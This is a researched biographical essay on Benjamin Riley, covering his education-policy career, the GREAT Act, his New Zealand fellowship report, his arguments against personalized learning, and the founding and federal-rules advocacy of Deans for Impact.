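# Benjamin Riley: from law and education policy to Deans for Impact and Cognitive Resonance

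## Law, education policy and a fellowship in New Zealand (to 2014)

Benjamin Riley is an American lawyer turned education reformer who now writes about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request). He founded Deans for Impact, a nonprofit that brings research on how people learn into teacher training, and later Cognitive Resonance, a venture and newsletter in which he assesses claims about AI using cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember, think and learn. He came to AI by an unusual route, through state government and school policy rather than computing. He made cognitive science central to his work in 2014, while at a ministry in Wellington trying to work out how New Zealand's schools should use their new broadband.

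### From the California attorney general's office to NewSchools

Riley earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Washington and his law degree at Yale, according to the National Education Policy Center's profile *Benjamin Riley*, and served as a deputy attorney general of California, a staff lawyer for the state. Little is on record about his work there. The University of Arkansas, in *U of A Dean Smith Founding Member of National Group*, described him as "working primarily on education-related policy issues", but the sentence also covers his next job. Neither that notice nor *Benjamin Riley*, a profile on the website of the educators' association ASCD, names a case or gives his dates of service. In *Science, Data and Decisions in New Zealand's Education System*, Riley (2014) counted more than eight years in public policy, which would put the start of that work in about 2006.

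By his own count he had spent the last four of those years as policy director of NewSchools Venture Fund, a nonprofit in Oakland, California. Fulbright New Zealand's page on his *Ian Axford (New Zealand) Fellowship in Public Policy* gives his full title as Director of Policy and Advocacy. Kim Smith, a social entrepreneur, founded NewSchools in 1998 with the venture capitalists John Doerr and Brook Byers. It practises venture philanthropy, raising money from donors and backing young education organisations much as an investor backs start-ups. Save Seattle Schools' *When Will Wealthy People Stop Trying to Run Public Education?* (2013), a blog post hostile to NewSchools, lists among the fund's ventures several chains of charter schools (publicly funded schools under independent management) and some of the best-known new routes into teaching, including Teach For America and the Relay Graduate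 School of Education. Riley's boss was the chief executive, Ted Mitchell, whom he later called his "professional and life mentor". Mitchell became undersecretary at the US Department of Education in 2014.

### The GREAT Act

The clearest result of Riley's work at NewSchools was a federal bill for teacher-preparation academies. Sawchuk (2015), in *Ed. School Deans Join Forces to Bolster Teacher Preparation*, reported that Riley "helped draft" it but did not say which parts were his. Kenneth Zeichner, a professor of teacher education at the University of Washington and the bill's most persistent critic, traced it to conversations in March 2011 between several members of Congress, leaders of NewSchools, Tim Knowles of the University of Chicago and the founder of Relay. Ravitch (2015), in *Kenneth Zeichner*, reprinted that account. Three months after those conversations, a bipartisan group of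 senators led by Michael Bennet, Lamar Alexander and Barbara Mikulski introduced the bill as the GREAT Teachers and Principals Act.

The scheme borrowed its design from charter schools. Under the U.S. Senate's *GREAT Teachers and Principals Act* (2011), a state that wanted a grant would name an "authorizer", which could be a state agency, another public body or a nonprofit. The authorizer would sign a charter with each academy, setting how many teachers it would produce and the minimum number and percentage of them who had to prove effective. Trainees would spend a significant part of their time in classrooms with mentor teachers and be certified only after showing a record of success with pupils. An academy that missed its targets would lose its charter.

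In return, the state would give up many of its usual controls. It could not require an academy's staff to hold advanced degrees or do research, and it could not require a set number of course credits or extra national accreditation. It would also have to treat the certificate as at least equal to a master's degree in education for teacher hiring, pay and promotion.

Universities objected at once. Sawchuk (2011), in *Higher Education Groups Oppose Teacher-Training Bill*, noted that the academies would be exempt from a state's rules for teacher preparation. DREDF, a disability-rights group, added in *GREAT Teachers and Principals Act* (2012) that the bill would put people who had not finished training in sole charge of classes. In a 2013 *Washington Post* column, which eSchool News excerpted in *Why the 'GREAT Teachers and Principals Act' is not great*, Zeichner also objected that the academies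 would be held to a weaker standard than other programs, and that pupils who already had the least prepared teachers would suffer for it. In *Venture Philanthropy and Teacher Education Policy in the U.S.* (2015), he and Cesar Peña-Sandoval examined how the fund had promoted the bill. They rejected both a market in teacher training and simply putting more money into the existing system, and asked for more openness about private influence on public policy.

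Supporters replied that the existing rules measured the wrong things. The office of Rep. Tom Petri, in *Petri Teacher and Principal Training Reforms Included in Bill*, cited a study in which 61 percent of education-school alumni said that such schools did not prepare graduates adequately. Thomas Arnett argued in Brookings' *ESSA unlocks teacher prep innovation* that state approval and accreditation reward inputs such as credit hours and professors' credentials, so education schools focus on those. He wrote that only new institutions whose survival depends on their graduates' results will do otherwise.

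The charge that academies would escape accountability is half right, because they would escape one kind but face another that most university programs did not. The question is then whether anyone can measure a new teacher's effect well enough to base a credential on it, and Zeichner had the stronger argument here. He pointed out that a student teacher works in an experienced teacher's classroom, so the pupils' progress mostly reflects the mentor. He also noted in Brookings' *Promoting innovation and maintaining high standards in teacher education through ESSA* that Relay, one of Arnett's examples of innovation, had already met state and national standards, which makes it hard to argue that those standards were keeping innovators out.

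The Senate version of the stand-alone bill died in committee, and a 2013 House version got no further than a subcommittee. But the sponsors had always meant the bill to fit inside a larger law, and in December 2015 President Obama signed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind as the main federal schools law and included a smaller version of the academies. Sawchuk (2015), in *ESEA-Rewrite Bill Includes Controversial Teacher-Prep Provisions*, explained that states were allowed, but not required, to spend on academies up to 2 percent of their money from the $2.3 billion teacher-quality program. The master's equivalence also became optional.

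Riley continued to defend the idea, though modestly. For *Painting the ESSA Canvas with Educator Preparation* (2017), New America asked him for evidence or for a state that had tried it. He answered, "There is no evidence of this in the higher education space." He added that nobody had good evidence for the existing system either, and called the academies a hypothesis worth testing. He opposed complete deregulation and wanted authorizers to be independent of the programs they judged. He compared the academies to a green-building label, a higher standard that programs would choose to meet. That position is more defensible than the 2011 bill, which would have required every state taking a grant to honour the certificates before anyone had tested the academies.

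### A change of subject in Wellington

In late 2012 Riley began looking into an Ian Axford Fellowship, a program that the New Zealand government set up in 1995 to bring mid-career American professionals into its public agencies. New Zealand was paying for fast broadband in schools and building them a national network, and from a distance it seemed to be making rapid progress. Riley planned to study digital learning, and in particular what should happen once the schools were connected.

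He started at the Ministry of Education in February 2014 and found that officials were struggling with the same question. Some assumed that the benefits would be large and that somebody could easily produce the evidence. On 28 February he sent several of them a short memo with what he called an "alternative vision". There was very little evidence, he wrote, for the usual claims about digital learning, such as that pupils no longer need to memorise facts because they have Google. He proposed to start from cognitive science instead. (The memo treats "the science of learning" as another name for the field; the phrase more often means the part of it that bears on teaching.)

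The memo centres on how memory works. People think with a working memory that holds very little at once, and they draw on a long-term memory that holds a great deal. A pupil who has not memorised the multiplication tables must use her working memory for simple sums, which leaves little for the harder problem they are part of. Facts in long-term memory therefore make reasoning possible, and search engines do not replace them. Riley concluded that schools should not pursue any use of technology that contradicts what is known about how the mind works. He did support some uses of technology, and suggested computer games that would assess pupils as they played, and tools with which teachers could share lessons and track the results.

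Much of this came from Daniel Willingham, a cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia who writes for teachers and was Riley's American mentor during the fellowship. Willingham's book *Why Don't Students Like School?* (2009) sets out nine principles, including that factual knowledge has to come before skill, that people remember what they have thought about, that nobody becomes proficient at a mental task without long practice, and that children are more alike than different in how they learn. Riley presented the nine as the scientific consensus. He relied on them again in his final report when he argued against personalized learning, which tailors the content and pace of study to each pupil.

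Several officials liked the memo, and Riley concluded that its argument applied to nearly every decision in a school system, not only those about computers. Almost everyone he asked advised against it, but he dropped digital learning for a much vaguer subject, the role of science and data in decisions by officials, principals and teachers.

He spent as much of the fellowship as he could in schools. By the time he wrote the report, he had visited 22 of New Zealand's roughly 2,600 schools, in and around Wellington and Auckland, in the north of the South Island and along the rural east coast of the North Island. The smallest had 18 pupils and the largest 1,300. He estimated that he had questioned more than 100 people, including pupils. In a footnote he said he hoped to reach 26 schools so that he could "misleadingly claim" to have seen one per cent of the system. He chose the schools for variety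 and did not claim they were a random sample, so his findings are best read as a visitor's observations.

### Gary Hawke's objections

Sir Peter Gluckman, chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, was an unusually prominent advocate of science in government. He argued that scientific evidence deserves a privileged place among the influences on policy because scientists follow procedures that limit the influence of belief and dogma. He did not think evidence should settle policy alone. Riley adopted this position but also printed a sharp attack on it by Gary Hawke, an economic historian and former head of the School of Government at Victoria University of Wellington.

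Hawke thought Gluckman wrongly assumed that science leads to innovation and innovation to prosperity, a view that Hawke said no serious historian of technology had held for years. He also accused Gluckman of ignoring how policy gets made. He wrote that Gluckman's recommendations tended to take the form "X is desirable, therefore government should generate X", without considering how a society agrees on its aims, what happens when aims conflict, or what goes wrong in carrying them out. He also distrusted the slogan "evidence based". In his view, people who say there is no evidence often just lack the knowledge to connect existing evidence to the matter in hand.

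Riley conceded much of this. His years with entrepreneurs had taught him that research more often confirms an innovation than produces one, and he agreed that "evidence-based policy" had become a tainted phrase. But he rejected the charge that Gluckman misunderstood politics, and Gluckman told him, "I've never said evidence makes policy". That clears Gluckman of the crudest version of the view, but it doesn't settle how much weight a minister should give a privileged input when it conflicts with cost or public opinion, which was the harder part of Hawke's complaint.

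Shaun Hendy, a physicist at the University of Auckland, argued that scientific advice involves value judgments. A government scientist who tests water may prefer a test with few false alarms, while the people who drink the water want one that misses nothing. Both choices are consistent with the science, so the adviser cannot give only neutral facts.

### Trust, and how schools decide

Riley himself raised the most serious difficulty for his argument. A series of studies by Dan Kahan of Yale University suggested that teaching people more science, the obvious remedy for decisions that ignore it, can backfire through what Kahan called identity-protective cognition. People depend on groups that share their values. When a position on a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty to the group, a member who gives it up risks losing standing with friends and colleagues, and so has a motive to reject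 evidence against it. People who reason well are better at finding grounds to reject it. Riley thought he had watched this happen to the Common Core, shared standards in reading and mathematics that about 45 American states had adopted with little controversy before opposition to them became a test of conservative loyalty.

He suspected that "the Ministry" and "the Sector", as New Zealanders called their officials and their schools, had become two such groups, and he concluded that rebuilding trust should be the country's first priority in education. He had fairly good evidence that trust was low. At one meeting, a junior policy analyst predicted that it would be many years before the ministry let her visit a school unsupervised, and nearly everyone at the table nodded. The evidence that group loyalty was the cause is much weaker, because he deliberately avoided asking why the two groups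 distrusted each other, fearing that he would seem to take sides.

Other parts of the report suggest a simpler cause, which is that schools had some reason to doubt the data. In a national poll, 87 per cent of principals denied that data from the National Standards gave a reliable picture. Those data rested on teachers' own judgments of their pupils. Riley found a similar puzzle in the main secondary-school qualification, where teachers mark some assessments and outside examiners mark others. At the second of its three levels in 2012, pupils in the poorest tenth of schools passed 68.7 per cent of the assessments marked in school and 51.4 per cent of those marked outside. In the richest tenth, the figures were 86.6 and 82.2 per cent. Riley left open the reason for the difference. Teachers in poor schools may have marked generously or steered pupils towards easier credits, or pupils in rich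 schools may simply have had more practice at exams.

He had also hoped to bring home a list of specific decisions that schools were facing, so that researchers could help with them, but he failed because he could rarely find one. A school would notice a problem, talk about it, try several small things at once and almost never check which of them had worked. Riley borrowed the description that decisions "accrete" from a study of an American school district, where researchers had spent three years and could identify only 45 decisions about teaching.

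A deputy principal in Auckland, for example, told Riley that new pupils could not speak in full sentences. Her school looked for a way to measure the problem, found few usable tools, and settled on a training package for its teachers. The staff had used the package before and it matched their philosophy, but the school did not really look into the research.

### The two recommendations

Riley called the first proposal Sector Stewardships. Ministry employees who volunteered would each spend one to three days at a school chosen at random from those that had also volunteered. They would not write a report, but each would bring back one problem the school was struggling with and try to help with it. Riley estimated that the program would cost about $3 million a year if every school took part. Adrienne Alton-Lee, who ran the ministry's program for summarising education research, worried that the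 plan left researchers out. Riley largely agreed, but wanted the ministry and the schools to start talking to each other first.

The second proposal concerned Alton-Lee's program, the Best Evidence Synthesis. Riley admired it, but teachers told him they had no time to read its reports, which were often 100 pages long. He asked the ministry to hire a designer to turn the findings into interactive graphics and a communications director to discuss them with teachers online. He also asked it to then test which methods changed what teachers did. Alton-Lee welcomed the idea, though her program had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and she doubted it could survive as it was.

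In mid-2014, as the report went to press, the ministry appointed its first chief education science adviser, Stuart McNaughton of Auckland University. Riley liked the principle but thought the post too junior, because its holder would report to a deputy secretary rather than to the head of the ministry. Three years later he told New America that he would love to see an American governor appoint such an adviser.

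## The argument against personalized learning (2014–2017)

Riley's memo had a handful of readers in a Wellington ministry, but the blog post that followed it, "Don't Personalize Learning", started a public argument. The post appeared by June 2014, during his fellowship, and EdSurge's *Too Personal?* called it the "first volley" in a debate that soon drew in several American writers on education technology. Riley made the case again in his New Zealand report that August. The fullest exchange came in 2015, when he and Alex Hernandez, a partner at the Charter School Growth Fund, adapted their posts into a forum for the magazine Education Next, *Should Personalization Be the Future of Learning?*

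Riley was attacking a view he had once held. He later wrote that he had spent years promoting personalized learning as a policy.

### What supporters meant by it

Riley looked to supporters of personalized learning for a definition. The Clayton Christensen Institute, a think tank, described a personalized experience as "increased student control over the time, place, path, and/or pace" of learning. The Aspen Institute wanted pupils to learn at any time, in any place and at any pace. Riley found two claims in such statements, which he called the path argument and the pace argument. The path argument is that pupils will learn more if they have more control over what they study. The pace argument is that they will learn more if they have more control over when and how quickly they study it.

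Other people used the phrase differently. After talking to more than a dozen specialists, a reporter concluded in an article published by KQED that it had two meanings in tension. It could mean software that takes each pupil through a fixed body of knowledge at her own speed, or a school in which pupils set their own goals. The first idea is old. Watters (2014), who was writing a history of teaching machines, pointed out that inventors had been promising devices for learning "at your own pace" for about a century.

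### The path argument

Riley objected to the path argument because what a child can learn next depends on what she already knows. If she lacks the background for new material, she gets frustrated and learns little. She also has trouble recognizing what she doesn't know. Riley described pupils who look up Francis Bacon, the philosopher of science, and write their essays from pages about the twentieth-century painter of the same name.

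In the New Zealand report, Riley supported this with a 2013 article by Paul Kirschner and Jeroen van Merriënboer. They wrote that many learners don't like or benefit from controlling their own tasks, because they cannot judge what a task demands or what they need. This is the most direct evidence in his case, since it concerns learner control. It doesn't show that every pupil should follow the same path. Willingham told Riley that he could imagine paths that were cumulative and also tailored to a pupil's ability or interests. Riley argued that pupils were unlikely to find such a path by choosing for themselves.

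Feldstein (2014), in *"Personalized Learning" Is Redundant*, replied that people teach themselves many things, and that it was "a bit of a straw man" to suppose that personalized learning leaves every decision to the pupil. The first point fits a hobby better than a school curriculum, which includes much that a child would never choose. The second point is fair and recurs throughout the dispute.

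Riley also cited two broader bodies of research. One was on Direct Instruction, a method with a specified curriculum in which the teacher controls nearly everything. He was answering the New Zealand Council for Educational Research, which had told the country's schools that learners "have to feel in charge of their own learning". By Riley's account, the education researcher John Hattie had pooled 304 studies covering 42,000 children and found an effect size of 0.82 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 79 per cent of it. If the figure is right, children can learn a great deal without being in charge, and the council's "have to" is wrong. But the figure is for one teaching method and doesn't compare pupils who had a choice of topic with pupils who had none, so it can't show that choice does harm.

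The other research was a 2006 review in which Kirschner and colleagues called the evidence against minimally guided teaching "overwhelming and unambiguous". The review supports Riley on guidance, since it counts against leaving pupils to work out a topic alone. Choice is a separate matter, because a pupil who chooses volcanoes over earthquakes can still get a fully guided lesson on volcanoes.

The science writer Annie Murphy Paul (2016), in *Against 'Personalized Learning'*, agreed with Riley about guidance but thought he had ignored motivation. She wrote that a large body of research shows people are more eager to learn when they have some choice, so teachers should build choices into the lessons they plan. Riley's later answer dealt only with pupils exploring the internet. He argued that they would struggle to tell good sources from bad, that they would not memorize facts by searching for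 them, and that what fascinates them online is mostly social media. These objections do not apply to a choice between lessons that a teacher has prepared.

### The pace argument

Riley rejected the argument for letting students set their own pace because thinking is hard and people avoid it when they can, a point he later raised against AI tutors. He argued that many children who control their own pace will go slowly, especially those already at risk of failing, and that the delay will compound.

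Riley feared that pupils who fell behind while working at their own pace would eventually "switch off" from school, and he wanted teachers to push them harder and faster. Suppose a mathematics course has 36 units, one for each week of the school year, and a ten-year-old may set her own pace. She finds the work tiring and spends a week and a half on each unit, so after 18 weeks she has finished 12 units and her classmates have finished 18. The six she hasn't reached include fractions, which she now needs for a science lesson on measurement. She follows little of the lesson, decides she is bad at this sort of thing and makes less effort, so each unit now takes her two weeks. By the end of the year she has finished 21 units, 15 fewer than her classmates.

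But if the whole class moves on every week, the same girl may reach fractions on time without the multiplication she needs for them. John Pane, who led the largest evaluations of personalized learning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described this problem in Education Next's *Strategies for Implementing Personalized Learning While Evidence and Resources Are Underdeveloped*. He wrote that pupils who start behind in ordinary schools probably spend most of their time on work they aren't ready for, and may never fill the gaps. He favoured flexible pacing, in which a pupil moves on once she shows she has learned the material. He was much less keen on self-pacing, because learners of all abilities sometimes avoid hard work. Pane's view supports Riley on who should set the pace, but also Hernandez, who didn't think the pace should be the same for everyone.

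Hernandez replied that schools had already dealt with the problem of slow pupils, and that most began by setting a "minimum pace". Riley took up the point in 2017, writing that schools that tried personalized learning often found they needed "guardrails" around content and speed, and so drifted back towards an ordinary course of study. Both men were describing the same adjustment. A minimum pace meets Riley's objection, but it takes back some of the control that the Christensen Institute's definition gave pupils.

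Feldstein "vehemently" disagreed with the premise. He thought the research showed that people think readily about things they enjoy, such as stories and puzzles, and that people differ in which ones they enjoy. Willingham's wording gives Feldstein some support. Willingham's principle is that people are naturally curious but not naturally good thinkers, and will avoid thinking "unless the cognitive conditions are right". Riley relied on the second half of this principle and said little about curiosity.

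### Are children more alike than different?

Riley's remaining premise was Willingham's principle that children are more alike than different in how they think and learn. If that is true, he argued, schools should build their teaching around what pupils share, and personalization loses one of its main justifications.

Hernandez read the same research differently. He said that cognitive scientists' doubts about sorting pupils came largely from "learning styles", the theory that each child has a preferred way of taking in information. Teaching to those styles had not raised achievement. He distinguished learning styles from differences in what children already know, which Willingham himself advised teachers on how to handle. In the kindergarten class of Hernandez's twin sons, some five-year-olds were reading chapter books while others were learning the sounds of letters.

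This is the weakest part of Riley's case. Even if all children learn by connecting new facts to old ones, they can still differ enormously in which facts they already know. His own first premise, that what a child can learn depends on what she knows, is a reason to give those two groups of five-year-olds different work. He accepted some of this. He wanted common expectations for each stage of schooling, with teachers finding ways to help pupils who fell behind.

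New Zealand's education ministry had already challenged him on this point in its official response to his report, which defined personalization as teaching "optimally matched with current levels of knowledge and skill" and asked what was wrong with that. Riley answered that the ministry was describing differentiated instruction. A teacher who uses test data to give some pupils a reading lesson while others read silently may be matching work to ability, he wrote, but there is nothing "personalised" about the experience. He compared the whole argument to whac-a-mole. His distinction is clear enough, but it limits his objection to pupil control, so the objection largely doesn't apply to software that assigns each child's next task.

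### Teachers' judgment against software's

Riley wanted teachers to make those assignments. Hernandez thought that teachers were a bottleneck, since one adult cannot give 25 children constant feedback, and that pupils could also get feedback from software and from each other. He added that experts often misjudge. In one study, experienced radiologists contradicted themselves 20 per cent of the time when they saw the same chest X-ray twice. In another, 28 per cent of intensive-care patients who died had at least one missed diagnosis. Hernandez guessed that teachers get at least one diagnosis in four wrong. He had no classroom data for this, and the argument supports using software only if software makes fewer mistakes than teachers.

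Riley replied that the claim about feedback was testable and that the evidence so far was lacking. He also said that Hernandez had admitted the evidence for personalized learning was "abysmal". Hernandez had applied the word only to student-driven learning, while going through the sceptics' objections, and he hoped that schools with better technology and more resources would do better than earlier ones had.

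Hernandez also claimed less for software than many enthusiasts did. He thought it suited basic skills and background knowledge, for part of the day, and would free teachers to lead discussion and other demanding work. Hess's *A Confession and a Question on Personalized Learning* supports that restriction. It contains a letter from Larry Berger, chief executive of Amplify, a company that sold personalized learning. Berger had spent a decade believing in what he called the "engineering" model, in which a company maps everything children need to learn, tests each child to find her place on the map, and uses an algorithm to pick her next lesson from a huge library. He had concluded that the map existed only for early reading and the quantitative parts of mathematics up to about age 14, that no test was precise enough to show what a child should learn the next day, and that the industry had built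 about 5 per cent of the library. His admission is more credible because it went against his commercial interest.

### Riley's alternative

By 2016 Riley was running Deans for Impact and describing himself as "the heretic in the edtech temple". In EdSurge's *Bursting the Personalization Bubble* (2016), he proposed an alternative in which teachers would design lessons using cognitive science and emphasise what pupils learn from one another, while keeping time for independent work and direct instruction. He had never opposed technology in schools, and he now suggested using it to find two pupils who had answered the same problem differently and might have an interesting debate. Dan Meyer of Desmos, which makes an online graphing calculator, had told him that software could do this.

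Riley based the social part of this plan on classrooms he had visited and conversations with people like Meyer, and offered no experimental evidence for it. He ended with a civic argument that an increasingly divided country should use its public schools to bring children together. In New Zealand he had criticised the research council for mixing claims about how people learn with claims about what schools should value. He was open that his civic argument was a claim about values. It does not draw on cognitive science, and a reader could accept it whatever the evidence on test scores.

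In *Personalization vs. How People Learn* (2017), published in Educational Leadership, Riley repeated the argument about memory from his Wellington memo and said there was "virtually" no evidence that personalized learning worked. He again recommended some uses of technology, such as screencasts in which pupils record their reasoning so that a teacher can find where it went wrong. Later that year he sounded milder, telling Herold (2017) in *The Case(s) Against Personalized Learning*, "There are tradeoffs here, and we at least need to acknowledge them." Herold also quoted Alfie Kohn, a progressive who thought personalized learning gave pupils too little control, and Michael Petrilli, a conservative who feared it gave them too much. Both could be right, since schools were using the name for very different things.

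### What evaluations have found

Riley was largely correct that rigorous evidence was scarce. He cited an evaluation of School of One, a New York City program that gave pupils customised daily mathematics schedules. The evaluation found no large effect, positive or negative, in the program's first two years. Supporters most often cited a 2015 RAND study of 62 schools, which found gains in the elementary grades. Riley noted that most of the schools had been selected competitively, so their other strengths might explain the gains.

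RAND's next study, *Informing Progress* (Pane, Steiner and colleagues, 2017), found smaller gains. It compared pupils in personalized-learning schools with similar pupils elsewhere and estimated a gain in mathematics that would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 53rd percentile. The gain in reading was similar but not statistically significant. Pane later reported in Education Next that the mathematics results of the 32 schools ranged from a 14-point gain to a 17-point loss, and that seven schools had significantly negative results in each subject. He warned that something other than personalized learning might have caused the average gain, because the researchers didn't assign pupils at random.

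These results provide little evidence for or against the path argument, because Pane and colleagues found that pupils in the study schools had no more choice of topics and materials than pupils nationally.

Experiments on tutoring software are more rigorous, but they test a different idea. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 results from 18 experiments on 11 programs in American schools. The average effect size was 0.271, which would move a pupil from the middle to about the 61st percentile. The average was 0.200 on standardized tests and 0.483 on tests that the researchers had written themselves, though the second estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Programs that ran for more than six months averaged only 0.110, which was also not significant. One reading program supplied just over half of the 77 results,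 so the overall average may not hold for tutoring software in general.

In these programs the software adapts the work to the pupil, so the gains are evidence for fitting lessons to what she knows, but not for letting her choose them. The best predictor of a program's effect was whether it included worked examples, which show every step of a solution. That fits Riley's case for explicit guidance, although the statistical model explained only about a quarter of the variation between results.

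Some newer evidence on student control goes against Riley. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (2025), a meta-analysis of simulation-based learning in higher education, found that students did better when the computer set their level of support, but seemed to do better when they chose how to progress through the tasks. University students have had far more practice managing their own work than the young children Riley worried about most, so the second result limits his argument about pace more than it refutes it.

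## Deans for Impact: changing how teachers are trained (2015–2022)

While arguing about software, Riley was also setting up an organisation to change how universities train teachers. It grew out of about two years of informal talks that he led with David Andrews, dean of education at Johns Hopkins University, and Tom Stritikus, a former dean at the University of Washington who had moved to the Gates Foundation. The talks therefore began before Riley left for Wellington.

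Deans for Impact opened in Austin, Texas, on 26 January 2015. It had 18 members, a $1 million grant from the Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Foundation, and Riley as its lead staff member. Deans for Impact (2015) put the members' combined enrolment at 15,000 trainee teachers a year.

### Members, principles and money

The members led programs at large public universities such as Arizona State, smaller private ones, and newer institutions such as Relay and the Boston Teacher Residency. Riley told Sawchuk that he wanted any dean in the country to be able to find a member whose program looked like their own.

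Every member had to accept four principles: using data to improve their programs, adopting common measures of results, testing which features of training work, and answering publicly for how their graduates performed. Many deans had little idea how their graduates did once they started teaching, and the principles addressed that problem.

Members also promised to use value-added measures, which were much more contentious. A value-added measure estimates a teacher's effect as the average difference between pupils' test scores and the scores predicted from their earlier results. Averaging these figures across a program's graduates gives an estimate of how well the program trains teachers.

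Critics first questioned the group's funding. Schooling in the Ownership Society's *New Schools Venture Fund creates new group for ed school deans* (2015), a hostile blog post, claimed that NewSchools was underwriting the group, but it gives no evidence for this and also mentions the Schusterman grant. Sawchuk found links through people Riley had worked with: Julie Mikuta, a former colleague at NewSchools, was senior director of education at the Schusterman foundation, and Ted Mitchell, his former boss there, was overseeing federal rules that the deans were about to support. Mercedes Schneider, a teacher and blogger whom Ravitch quoted at length, also named Schusterman as the funder and reported that the foundation had given NewSchools $500,000 in 2013. Schusterman therefore funded both organisations, but nothing on record shows that NewSchools funded Deans for Impact.

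Schneider thought the connections mattered anyway. The foundation had also given more than $1 million to Teach For America, whose recruits trained for five weeks, and Riley had helped draft the GREAT Act. She warned the deans that he might use their universities to try out the bill's charter-style academies, which could then replace them, though she said she might be wrong. The group's main programs instead changed courses inside existing institutions. Her complaint that the deans had accepted judgment by test scores was more accurate, although they had also listed classroom observations and other assessments.

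### The federal rules

On the day of the launch, the deans wrote to Arne Duncan, the education secretary, to support rules his department had proposed the month before. Each state would have to rate every educator-preparation program as low-performing, at risk, effective or exceptional. The ratings would draw on graduates' hiring rates, surveys of school districts and the progress of graduates' pupils. Programs with poor ratings would lose access to federal TEACH grants, worth up to $4,000 a year to students who commit to teaching a high-need subject in a low-income area. The department planned to delay the penalties until 2020, but the deans asked for 2018 because they feared the field would otherwise not take the rules seriously.

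Most of the field did not want such rules. The department had already received more than 1,700 public comments, nearly all critical. The American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education (AACTE), which represents education schools, called the proposal federal overreach and objected to tying student aid to a program's rating. The EDU Ledger's *Education Deans Support Use of Teacher Prep Data* describes a panel at which Riley asked AACTE's president, Sharon Robinson, why she opposed it. She answered that she would celebrate the rules if she thought they helped colleges understand their results. She preferred reform from within, such as edTPA, an assessment in which trainees show they are ready to teach. Riley complained that "the very people who should be leading that movement are fighting it".

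Another objection was that states would have to build systems for tracking graduates without enough federal money to pay for them. In the American Council on Education's *Education Department Releases Final Teacher Preparation Regulations* (2016), a spokesman for the council called the final version costly, complex and burdensome.

The teachers' unions objected mainly to the use of pupils' results. In Iasevoli (2016), *New Federal Teacher-Prep Rules Draw Praise and Criticism*, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers predicted that programs would steer graduates away from the schools that most needed them, where good results are harder to get. Lily Eskelsen García of the National Education Association said that no research linked pupils' scores to the education school, "three or four levels away", that had trained their teacher.

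Statisticians designed value-added measures partly to deal with Weingarten's problem, by comparing pupils with their own earlier scores. Eskelsen García's objection is harder to meet. A graduate who joins a well-run school with a good mentor may do well despite mediocre training, and it is hard to separate the effects of the school from those of the training in the figures. Karen Gallagher, the dean at the University of Southern California and a founding member of Deans for Impact, admitted that there was little research in this area. Such limited research was a weak basis for financial penalties, though a better one for collecting the data.

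The department announced the final rules on 12 October 2016. The rules let each state decide how to measure pupils' learning and delayed the first penalties until 2021–22. AACTE acknowledged that the department had listened to some of its concerns. Riley called the release "a major victory", according to USC Today's *Secretary of Education explains new teacher-prep rules during USC Rossier visit*.

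Within six months, Republicans repealed the rules using the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent regulations by a simple majority. The House voted for repeal by 240 to 181 in February 2017, and the Senate did so by 59 to 40 in March, with eight Democrats in favour. President Trump signed the repeal on 27 March, before any program had lost a grant under the ratings. The act also bars an agency from issuing a new rule in substantially the same form, as Teach the Vote's *Federal Update* (2017) pointed out.

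After the House vote, with repeal likely but the Senate yet to decide, Riley was calm. "It's not unexpected, it's not earth shattering, and it's not concerning," he said in Iasevoli (2017), *Will Push to Improve Schools of Ed Continue Without Teacher-Prep Regs?* He argued that many states were already improving teacher training and would continue. He worried more about states such as Utah, which was letting people into teaching with very little preparation. Gallagher, however, thought programs would not report on their graduates unless they had to. Her view is closer than Riley's to the deans' 2015 letter, which argued that even delaying the penalties would lead the field to ignore the rules.

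### A rival group of deans

In November 2016, 20 deans formed Education Deans for Justice and Equity. Ravitch (2016), in *Yay Deans for Justice and Equity Organize to Counter Reformer Funded Deans*, welcomed the group as a counterweight to Deans for Impact. Its founder, Kevin Kumashiro of the University of San Francisco, had publicly opposed the federal rules. The group's January 2017 declaration, *Public Education, Democracy, and the Role of the Federal Government*, opposed treating education as a competitive market. It also objected to education-school regulations that lacked a sound research base and made inequality worse.

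The declaration does not mention Deans for Impact, however, and four of the group's founding members were among the 235 current and former education leaders who signed it. One of them, Robert Pianta of the University of Virginia, had written that he was "embarrassed" by his profession's resistance to evaluation. Apparently, a dean could object to markets in schooling and still want data on graduates.

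Members of Deans for Impact, writing in Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, stressed the variety of their institutions, which included historically black and Hispanic-serving ones. They accepted responsibility for the quality of their graduates and said they wanted to use data to improve their programs, and there was some early evidence that they meant it. By Education Next's count, 15 of the 24 schools that belonged in September 2015 were cooperating with the National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy group that rates training programs. Two years earlier, only a tenth of education schools nationally had cooperated fully.

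Their position did not address an objection from Paul Thomas, an education professor whom Ravitch also quoted. Thomas thought accountability had never been the problem, because good training can do little when conditions in schools or in children's lives prevent teachers from teaching well.

### *The Science of Learning*

The group's other project, which outlasted the rules, was to connect research on learning with classroom practice. Riley and the deans had planned this from the start, and in September 2015 they published *The Science of Learning*, a six-page summary of the research. Members developed it with Willingham and Paul Bruno, a former middle-school science teacher. In *Lionel Messi and The Science of Learning* (2015), Deans for Impact called the summary a "program paper", by analogy with a policy paper, because it was meant to influence the people who design teacher training.

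The summary covers six questions: how pupils understand new ideas, how they retain information, how they solve problems, how they apply learning in new situations, what motivates them, and which popular beliefs about learning are wrong. Under each question, one column gives findings from cognitive science and the other gives their classroom uses, with references to the research. The section on false beliefs includes learning styles and the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains.

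One finding is that pupils need practice to learn new facts, but some kinds of practice work much better than others. The summary recommends spreading practice over weeks or months and having pupils recall material from memory. Suppose a teacher wants her class to remember the three branches of the US government. If pupils read the facts at the start of class for ten days, they get repeated practice but never recall anything. If they play a review game, they recall the facts several times, but all in one lesson. A short quiz each week for ten weeks combines recall with spacing. Pupils have a week to forget between quizzes, and recalling a fact strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. The quiz needn't count towards a grade, since its purpose is practice.

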